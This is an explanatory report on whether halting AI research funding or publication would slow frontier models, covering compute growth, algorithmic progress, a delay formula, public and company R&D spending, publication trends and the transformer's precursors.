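# Would Halting AI Research Funding and Publication Slow Frontier Models?

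## What a halt would stop, and how a delay is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. In 2026 the best known are the GPT series of the American company OpenAI and the Claude series of its rival Anthropic. Their developers draw on ideas from their own researchers, other companies, universities and public institutes. Some people who fear the consequences of more capable AI want this research to slow down or stop. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?*, a web page that accompanies a book on superintelligence, argues for outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms. Apart from whether a halt is wise, both demands raise a factual question about the delay it would cause, meaning how much later a given capability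 would arrive with the halt than without it.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers make a frontier model in two main stages. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as training a predictor on a very large body of data. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

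Researchers grade the result by its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test set.

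In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants at this stage. Pretraining loss doesn't measure any of this learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149; much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

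The omission is large enough to affect any estimate of delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measures the same effect using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. At a fixed pretraining loss, the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the scores of the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this ratio holds for closed frontier models.

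Both stages use compute, methods and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers also use compute to test ideas in trial runs before training a full-size model. A shortage of this experimental compute would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of bigger models. Methods include the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the choice between a larger model and more text. Data means the text for pretraining and the tasks for reinforcement learning.

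Better methods and better data are hard to measure separately. Better methods are usually called algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that gives the same performance for less training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes gains from data quality under that name. One argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that most of the measured improvement comes from better data, such as heavily filtered web text and text generated by other models. If that is right, a halt that stopped machine-learning papers but left the companies' data suppliers alone would leave much of this progress unaffected.

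### Four kinds of halt

"Pausing research" can mean several things. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists possible routes, including persuading funders to stop, changing the publishing system so that results spread less, reducing the supply of compute, and halting whole categories of work. These act on different inputs, and each would leave some AI work running.

Under a *public-funding halt*, governments, universities and foundations stop paying for research that makes AI more capable, while companies keep spending. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

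A *publication halt* means that nobody releases papers, code or weights (a model's trained parameters) that reveal better methods. Private work continues, and it can move fast without outsiders noticing. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed the pretraining loss of its models since 2022, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Whatever mix of compute, data and methods produced the change, the work happened inside the company, so a publication halt would have allowed it, though OpenAI's researchers would have had fewer outside papers to read.

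A *full research halt* also stops work on better methods everywhere, including inside companies. Developers could still train larger models with existing methods, and the supply of hardware for this keeps growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Meta's Hyperion data centre should have more than twice the capacity of today's largest known site by January 2028.

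A *compute cap* does roughly the reverse. It limits the computing power developers may use to train models or run experiments, but leaves them free to look for methods that do more within the limit. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, a model from 2020, yet Epoch AI reports that it does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. A cap on training runs at the GPT-3 level would have allowed it. However, the example overstates what research could achieve under a cap, because OpenAI had far more than GPT-3's compute for experiments while it worked out the methods. A cap that also covered experiments would probably have held back some of those methods.

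Actual proposals often combine these measures or fall between them. For example, Pachocki's suggestion of common limits on pretraining loss would restrict a result rather than an input. A company that reached the limit could not go past it by adding compute or using a better pretraining method, but it could still improve its models through reinforcement learning.

### From a lost method to a delay in years

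Researchers usually measure a method's value in compute, so estimating the delay from a halt means finding the gain that the halt would prevent and converting it into time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to look at algorithmic progress: less compute for the same capability, or more capability for the same compute. The compute-equivalent gain connects them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

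1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and without the new method, and record its performance *p*.
2. Train a model with the same compute *C* and with the new method, and record its performance *p\**.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that the old approach would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

If the old approach would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues devised the measure for improvements that developers make after initial training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it works for any change of method.

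The measured gain from a new method depends on the test. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train a model to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900-fold on instruction following but found none on many other language tasks. The gain can also depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function *f(C)*, meaning that the new method with compute *C/f(C)* matches the old one with compute *C*. They compared the transformer, the 2017 network design beneath most current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before it. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better level that takes more compute to reach. Such scale-dependent innovations complicate the idea of a full research halt, because developers could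 get growing gains from an old discovery just by enlarging their models.

Effective compute puts hardware and methods on one scale by multiplying training compute by the accumulated gain from better methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* expresses the same idea as how much larger a training run would have to be to match a model's performance without the better methods. If methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in last year's terms.

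Suppose that effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *g* every year, and that a halt deprives developers of methods worth a gain *L*. On every date they then have only 1/*L* of the effective compute they would have had. To get back to where they would have been, they need enough extra time *d* for growth to make up the shortfall, so *gᵈ = L*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the conversion:

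delay in years = ln(lost gain) / ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, the low end of the 4 to 5 range that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends. Suppose also that better methods multiply effective compute by 3 each year, near the bottom of the three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which run from about 3 to 4. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 12 each year. If a halt deprives developers of a threefold gain in effective compute, the delay is ln 3 / ln 12 = 1.10 / 2.48 = 0.44 years, a little over five months.

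Losing a year's worth of better methods therefore causes less than half a year of delay, because growing compute makes up the loss. Since the delay is calculated from logarithms, errors in the growth rate change it fairly little. The rate for methods is very uncertain: *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If compute grows 4 times a year, the delay from losing a threefold gain in methods is about six months at the low end of that interval and two and a half months at the high end.

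The choice of *g* needs more care when the halt continues, because the formula assumes that growth returns to its old rate after a single loss. If methods stopped improving for good, only compute would grow, by a factor of 4 a year in the example, and the shortfall would widen every year. A capability due one year after the halt began would arrive after ln 12 / ln 4, or 1.8 years, and one due after two years would take 3.6. The delay therefore depends on the capability, and is longer for capabilities that were further off when the halt began.

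The delay can also shrink after a halt ends. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that if companies may not train better models but may still do research, they build up a stock of unused discoveries, called an overhang. Once the limit ends, or one company breaks it, the stored discoveries go into the next model all at once, and development may return to something close to its original path. A compute cap can also create an overhang of ideas, and a full research halt can create an overhang of idle chips if developers see little point in using them all on old training methods.

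### Delaying the leader and delaying the followers

The numbers in the formula differ between developers. The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and followers reach the same capability later, usually at lower cost. The leader has to find methods that nobody has shown to work, while followers already know the capability is possible and can often read how it was done, hire someone who did it, or train a model on the leader's outputs.

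The rates of progress differ accordingly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of about 60 a year, compared with 3 or 4 in most estimates of progress in methods. The 60 is shaky because it is a subjectively weighted average of the slopes of lines through the most efficient models at each capability level, and Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of points. Still, one would expect a large difference in this direction if followers can copy.

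Delaying the leader changes when a capability first exists, while delaying followers changes how many organisations have it and how soon. This distinction matters most for a publication halt. The leader would lose access to new papers from universities and rivals. Followers would lose those too, along with whatever the leader had been publishing, which may be more useful to them than everything else combined. Such a halt could leave the date of the next frontier model almost unchanged and still put followers many months further behind. If the halt bound only the leader, followers would close the gap, and the frontier would then advance at the pace of whichever follower overtook the leader.

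### Why no single study can settle the question

Measuring a delay requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and only one of these can be observed. Nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without the paper that introduced the transformer, for example. Counting that paper's entire benefit as the loss without it could overstate the loss, because another team might have found the same design a few months later. The loss is the benefit of the idea during the time someone else would have taken to find it, and the historical record doesn't show how long that would have been.

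The answer has to be pieced together from evidence that bears on parts of it. Funding and publication records show the most work a halt could affect. The history of a single idea, such as the transformer, can show how close other people were to it. In controlled experiments, researchers can measure how much a method helps by training models with and without it. Growth models and expert surveys can be used to estimate how much progress would be lost to a cut in money, staff or compute, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Comparing how long rivals take to match a method with and without a paper to work from gives an idea of how much time publication saves them. Companies' own disclosures give some indication of how fast work proceeds when little of it is made public. Past cuts and moratoria in other sciences are the closest thing to a real trial, but private companies in those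 fields seldom had as much money ready to take over the work.

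## Who pays for AI research, and how much of it is published

Halting public funding can delay only work that depends on public money, and halting publication can hold back only results that would otherwise have been released. Budgets, company accounts and publication counts put rough limits on how much each halt could affect.

### Government money

US federal agencies had about $4.2 billion for AI research and development (R&D) in the 2025 financial year. This total combines two sets of figures from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), one for programmes devoted to AI and one for the AI part of other computing programmes. The table shows each agency's total in millions of dollars, rounded.

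| Agency | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (White House request) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Department of War, with its research agency DARPA | 806 | 855 | 636 |
| Department of Energy | 468 | 646 | 531 |
| Other agencies | 543 | 536 | 391 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

The largest share goes to the National Institutes of Health, which presumably spend most of it on using AI in medicine. The NSF and the Department of War are more likely to pay for new general methods. Together they had about $1.7 billion, part of which went to robotics, security and education. A halt to public funding would cover only research that makes AI more capable, so it would remove well under $4.2 billion.

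The European Union spends less through its common budget. In October 2025 the European Commission set a goal of doubling yearly AI spending under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to more than €3 billion, which implies it was spending around €1.5 billion. National governments add their own grants.

China's figure is much less certain. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated with low to moderate confidence that public spending was a few billion dollars in 2018, and were more confident that it did not reach tens of billions. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American research centre, checked their work and found substantially smaller sums in one of the main grant programmes, mainly because it used a different rule for what counts as AI. By contrast, the security company Recorded Future judged in 2025 that China's government-led AI funding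 probably exceeded that of the US federal and state governments, though this funding may well include more than research grants.

Total science budgets allow a crude check. US federal R&D of all kinds came to about $192 billion in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), so AI took about 2.2% of it. The Chinese government spent $133 billion on R&D in 2023, adjusted for differences in prices, according to Caixin Global (2026). If AI got the same share in China as in the US, it received about $2.9 billion, and if it got three times that share, nearly $9 billion. On these assumptions, the US federal government, the EU and the Chinese government together spend roughly $9 billion to $15 billion a year on AI research.

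### Company money

OpenAI's R&D costs rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. The 2025 amount was over half of the company's $34 billion in total spending, based on figures in *OpenAI spending hit $34 billion last year ahead of planned IPO* (Tanna, 2026), and about 4.6 times the entire US federal budget for AI research.

The R&D spending in a company's accounts includes the cost of training models that go on sale, but most of OpenAI's seems to go into finding out what works. Epoch AI estimates that the company used about $5 billion of compute for R&D in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The other $4.5 billion, which was more than all US agencies together had for AI that year, paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and similar work.

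Other developers spend a similar share of their costs on R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on it in 2025, or 42% of its costs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their finances when they went public, are much smaller. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, or 59% of its costs, and MiniMax spent $142 million in nine months, or 45%. Google and Meta don't report AI research spending separately from the rest of their R&D.

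Companies spend much larger sums on chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make capital investments of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, more than 170 times the US federal AI research budget. The ratio is a poor guide to research spending, because the four companies rent out much of the equipment, use it to serve customers, or run older businesses on it. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier developers account for only a minority of the world's AI compute.

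The comparison with OpenAI's R&D is fairer, but public funding is still a small part of the total. However, spending is a poor measure of ideas. Companies spend most of their research budgets on compute, while a university group can work out a method on a few chips and leave the expensive scaling to others. If company experiments draw on ideas from universities, halting public funding could do more damage than its share of the money suggests.

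### Grant cuts and falling shares

In its 2026 budget request, the White House asked for a third less money for AI research than in 2025, with cuts of 42% at the NSF and 41% at the National Institutes of Health. The request conflicted with the administration's stated aim of American dominance in AI. The National Science and Technology Council attributes part of the decrease to the habit of requesting less than agencies end up spending, and part to a search for savings.

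Congress rejected most of the proposed cut. The White House had requested $3.9 billion for the NSF as a whole, but in January 2026 Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. AI grants therefore did not shrink nearly as much as the White House had proposed.

The NSF canceled more than 1,400 grants in April and May 2025. The cancellations mostly affected research on education, diversity and misinformation, so the damage to work on AI methods was probably smaller than the total suggests. The cancellations don't show up in the budget table because the agencies based their 2025 estimates on what Congress had appropriated, not on what reached researchers. Any effect on frontier models would also take years to appear, so a doctoral project interrupted in 2025 is unlikely to have changed a model that a company released in 2026.

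Private funding also suffered a shock in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell as investors compared the cost of AI infrastructure with the revenue it brought in. Shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computing power, lost more than 30% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). AI shares fell further in November.

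At the end of October the big companies had barely changed their plans. Fitzgerald's tally shows that Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. The four had already spent over $515 billion of the year's total. But these forecasts predate the November falls, and a company can't easily stop a half-finished building project, so cuts would show up first in the plans for 2027. The companies also have less financial room than they used to, because the five largest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in and must find the rest elsewhere, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026).

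Among the frontier developers, Anthropic is the best protected against a funding halt. It had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion at the end of June, according to the share-sale documents cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Based on figures in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), compute cost the company about $5.6 billion in the second quarter. At that rate, its cash would last almost six years without revenue. At the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI gives for the third quarter, it would last a little over three. But Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, which it can't pay for from savings.

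OpenAI depends more on investors. TechSpot reports that it lost about $21 billion on operations in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If investors became reluctant, research would be an obvious place to cut. Cutting its 2025 R&D spending by a quarter would save $4.8 billion, more than the US government spends on AI research. A long slump in AI shares could therefore take more money out of research than a halt to public funding.

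### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

Companies dominate model building even more than they dominate spending. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced 5, and universities on their own produced one. Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, for advances in performance, historical importance or high citation counts, so the list is not a full count, but only a very different selection would change the overall pattern.

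The order is reversed for papers, with universities producing 68% of AI publications in 2024, government institutions about 12% and companies 11.5%. But these shares count every paper equally, and most of the roughly 258,000 papers published that year have no bearing on frontier language models.

Citations give a better idea of influence. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, those from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Part of that fall comes from how the Stanford team sorted the papers, rather than from a retreat from publishing, because joint papers by companies and universities go into a separate category. In 2024 researchers at Google contributed to seven of the top 100 and researchers at Microsoft to five, so at least some of the companies' influential work appears in joint papers. Tools for scientists and surveys of a field also attract many citations, but they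 may do nothing for the next frontier model.

The same list shows why a publication halt would need international agreement. American institutions contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, down from 64 in 2021, while Chinese institutions contributed to 41, up from 33. A halt in the United States alone would not stop a large and growing share of influential papers.

### From full papers to withheld methods

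Companies now publish much less detail about their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 gave the number of parameters, the sources of the training text and the compute used. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The report consists largely of test results and a discussion of risks, so a rival could use it to judge GPT-4's performance but not to build the model.

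Google restricted publication later, after its researchers had published the transformer in 2017 and many of the methods that followed. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more colleagues to approve a paper before release. A six-month delay is far weaker than a publication halt, but because the leading models change several times a year, it still keeps a new method from competitors for much of its useful life.

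Across the industry, developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for only 4, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020, open and withheld code were about equally common. Withholding code doesn't always keep the method secret, since a good paper may describe it well enough for others to write the code themselves.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, is weaker evidence of the same trend. The average score fell from 58 to 40 between the two latest editions, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report. But the average was only 37 in the first edition, in 2023, and the researchers changed many of the questions for the latest edition. The score also covers matters such as working conditions and usage policies, which don't help a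 rival train a better model.

Several Chinese developers have taken the opposite course. In December 2024 DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model with a long report on its design, how the company trained it with low-precision arithmetic, and how many chip hours the training took. A month later it released the weights of R1, a reasoning model, with a report explaining the reinforcement learning used to train it. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have also released weights with technical reports. DeepSeek did not release its training data, which is a large omission if data quality accounts for much of recent progress.

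Most fully open models come from nonprofits. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the data, code and weights of its Olmo models. One Olmo model matches Grok 4 closely on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, a result the Stanford report attributes to careful selection of training data. In August 2025 the NSF and the chip company Nvidia promised the institute $152 million to build open models, about half of it from the NSF. A halt to public funding would therefore take money from the developer that discloses the most without taking any from a company that publishes nothing.

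### Where widely used methods came from

Looking up who invented the methods in recent open models also shows who supplies ideas. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 models, for example, combine six of the ten methods in the table, and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon.

| Method | What it does | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts (1991, large-scale form 2017) | Uses only a few parts of the network for each token | MIT and the University of Toronto, then Google |
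| Adam (2014) | Sets the size of each training step separately for every parameter | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich |
| SwiGLU (2020) | Lets one signal in a layer control how much of another passes | Google |
| Rotary position encoding (2021) | Marks a token's position by rotating the vectors that represent it | Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen |
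| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with fewer slow transfers of data to and from memory | Stanford University and the University at Buffalo |
| Direct preference optimization (2023) | Trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model | Stanford University |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Reduces the memory a model needs while it writes | Google |
| GRPO (2024) | Grades each answer against other answers to the same question | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking Universities |
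| Muon (2024) | Coordinates the changes to a whole matrix of parameters | Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, with collaborators |

Four of the ten came from universities alone, three from companies, two from mixed origins, and one from an individual. The academic share is far larger than the figures for money or models would suggest. This fits the idea that universities can contribute cheap methods that companies then use at scale.

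GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, shows how compact such a method can be. The model writes a group of answers to one question and a scoring rule gives each a reward. The training procedure then calculates an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Earlier methods usually needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, and GRPO doesn't. Anyone who has read the formula can try the method. Without the paper, other teams would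 have had to think of it themselves, though that might not have taken long.

It is harder to say how many of the academic methods needed public money. FlashAttention acknowledges support from the NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the US Navy's research office, but also from a long list of companies. Without the public grants, the companies might have paid more, or the same researchers might have done the work as employees.

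A count like this also gives every method equal weight. Epoch AI reports an analysis that traces most of a large gain in efficiency to two changes, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Google published the first, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the second. If the methods were weighted by effect, the companies' share would be much higher than three in ten. A different choice of ten methods could also easily move the count by two or three in either direction.

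The table's largest gap is companies' unpublished work. Outsiders can trace a method's origin only if someone has published it, so the table omits any secret improvements at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Work on data is probably a big part of what is missing. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and the data supplier Surge AI has had over $1 billion in revenue. Little of this work is published. The academic share of all methods used at the frontier must therefore be smaller than the share in open models, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

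A count of methods also leaves out the researchers whom companies hire. Diederik Kingma, one of the two inventors of Adam, joined the founding team of OpenAI and later worked at Google and Anthropic. Keller Jordan went to OpenAI soon after releasing Muon. Both brought skills that a company couldn't have got from reading their papers. The NSF lists training future AI researchers among the purposes of its 2026 budget, and companies hire many of the graduates. Immigration is also less able to make up for any researchers the United States fails to train, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI.

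A doctorate in the United States takes five years or more, so a halt in public funding starting now would reduce the supply of new researchers mainly after 2030. Some of the effect would come sooner, because enrolled students would lose their support. Companies could pay for doctoral training themselves or hire promising students before they finish. For the price of a single large training run, they could support a great many students.

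## Whether the transformer was an obvious idea

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. People who think a halt would cause years of delay often point to it, because one paper by eight people changed the design of nearly every later frontier model. People who expect little delay answer with an argument that tends to mix up three claims: that the transformer was obvious before anyone had built it, that another group would soon have found it, and that a different design could have done the same job. The second can be true even if the first is false, because an idea may surprise everybody even when several teams are only a few months away from it. A halt just before June 2017 would have delayed frontier models by many years only if nobody else was close to the transformer and no other design could have replaced it.

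### The bottleneck in recurrent networks

The leading language models before 2017 were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it calculates a new state from the current token and the previous state:

*hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)*

Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t* and *hₜ* is the state after reading it. The network can't calculate the state after token 1,000 until it has the state after token 999, which depends on the state after token 998, and so on back to the start.

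This makes earlier words hard to retain. In the podcast episode *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine* (What's Your Problem, 2025), transformer co-inventor Jakob Uszkoreit uses the sentence "The frog didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To work out that "it" means the frog, a recurrent network has to preserve the frog through six updates of its state. Over hundreds of words, it tends to lose such details.

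It also wastes hardware. AI chips are fast because they do many simple calculations at once, and a chain of dependent steps uses little of that capacity at a time. Noam Shazeer, another of the inventors, explains in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that when a chip multiplies one state by a table of parameters, it spends 99% of the time fetching the table from memory. Developers can use each fetch for many texts at once, but the states of those texts then fill the chip's memory, which limits the size of the model and the length of the texts.

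Google ran into this earlier than most because it had so much data. Uszkoreit told the investment firm a16z that, as far as he knew, the company's first neural translation system never trained on all the translated text it had, because the LSTMs were too slow. Google's search data offered thousands of times more text. On that data, crude networks that ignored word order or looked only at pairs of neighbouring words beat LSTMs, because they trained 10 to 100 times faster and could process far more examples. This result, about two years before the transformer paper, convinced Uszkoreit's group that they needed a network that could process a whole text in parallel without ignoring word order.

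### How self-attention works

In self-attention, the network updates every word by comparing it directly with every other word in the text. It first turns each word into three lists of numbers, using parameters it has learned. The *query* represents what the word needs to know, the *key* represents what the word offers to others, and the *value* is the information it passes on. The whole operation fits in one line:

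Attention(*Q, K, V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row for each word, and *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. Take three words from the frog sentence, "frog", "road" and "it", and suppose the query for "it" is (1, 1, 0, 2). The network multiplies this query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for that key. It then divides the scores by √4 = 2 and converts them into weights.

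| Word | Key | Score | Score / 2 | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| frog | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| road | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| it | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The softmax function converts the scaled scores into weights. It raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11, so that the weights add up to 1. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives (6.7, 2.4). The new representation of "it" contains a lot of information from "frog" and some from "road". Since roads don't get tired, a later layer can use the word "tired" in the full sentence to work out that "it" refers to the frog.

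The division by √*d* matters in large networks, though it looks like a detail. Without it, long queries and keys produce large scores, softmax puts almost all the weight on one word, and training has almost no signal for adjusting the rest.

No word's update depends on another word's update in the same layer. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the chip can calculate the million scores in *QKᵀ* with one large matrix multiplication, while an LSTM would need 1,000 sequential steps. Any two words are also a single step apart, regardless of their distance in the text. The parallel computation helps mainly in training, when the full text is already available, because a transformer still generates an answer one token at a time.

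The drawback of self-attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the number of operations per layer as roughly *n²d* for self-attention and *nd²* for a recurrent network, where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *d* is here the size of each token's representation. If each representation has 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent network for a 50-token sentence, but nearly 200 times as many for a 100,000-token text, which is why researchers kept looking for alternatives.

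### Precursors from 2014 to 2017

Attention began as a fix for recurrent networks. Early neural translators encoded a sentence as a single list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that one list couldn't hold enough information about a long sentence. Their network kept a separate state for every source word and calculated a weighted average of those states before writing each word of the translation. They trained it and an ordinary translator on the same English and French texts, with sentences of up to 50 words. Their network scored 26.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, while the ordinary translator scored 17.8. Its quality also didn't fall as sentences got longer. But both halves of the system were still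 recurrent, so having to process words one at a time remained a bottleneck.

Two years later a Google team removed the recurrence for a simpler task. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) built a network that used attention to compare the words of two sentences and judge whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. It matched the 86.3% accuracy of the best LSTM-based rival with about a ninth of the parameters. An optional step that compared the words within each sentence raised accuracy to 86.8%. This step took products of transformed words and then applied a softmax, much as the transformer does. However, the network only classified sentence pairs. It didn't write text or stack layers of attention.

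Self-attention was spreading outside Google too. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017), from IBM and the University of Montreal, used it to summarise the states of an LSTM. The paper mentions that another team, working on question answering, had proposed the same mechanism at about the same time.

The nearest competitor, Facebook's *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017), appeared in May 2017, a month before the transformer. It replaced the recurrent translator with a convolutional one, in which each layer combines a few neighbouring words and can process all positions at once. The new model marked word positions with learned numbers, used shortcuts around layers to make deep networks trainable, and used dot-product attention to the source sentence in every layer of the half that writes the translation.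 All of these features also appear in the transformer in some form. The convolutional model beat Google's LSTM translator and produced translations about ten times faster. Its remaining difference from the transformer was how words of the same sentence exchanged information. With windows of five words, six convolutional layers cover only 25 words, so distant words can interact only in a deep network.

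| Work | Uses a recurrent network | Attention within a sentence | Writes new text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bahdanau and colleagues, September 2014 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parikh and colleagues, June 2016 | No | Optional | No |
| Lin and colleagues, March 2017 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gehring and colleagues, May 2017 | No | No | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues, June 2017 | No | Yes | Yes |

### What was new in June 2017, and who doubted it

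The novelty was to rely on self-attention alone. Vaswani and colleagues describe the transformer as, to the best of their knowledge, the first model to turn one sequence into another that way, without recurrence or convolution. They also added new parts, running eight smaller attention calculations side by side in each layer so that different ones could track different relationships, and scaling the attention scores by √*d*. The larger version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, against 25.2 for Facebook's convolutional model and 26.4 for the best combination of several models.

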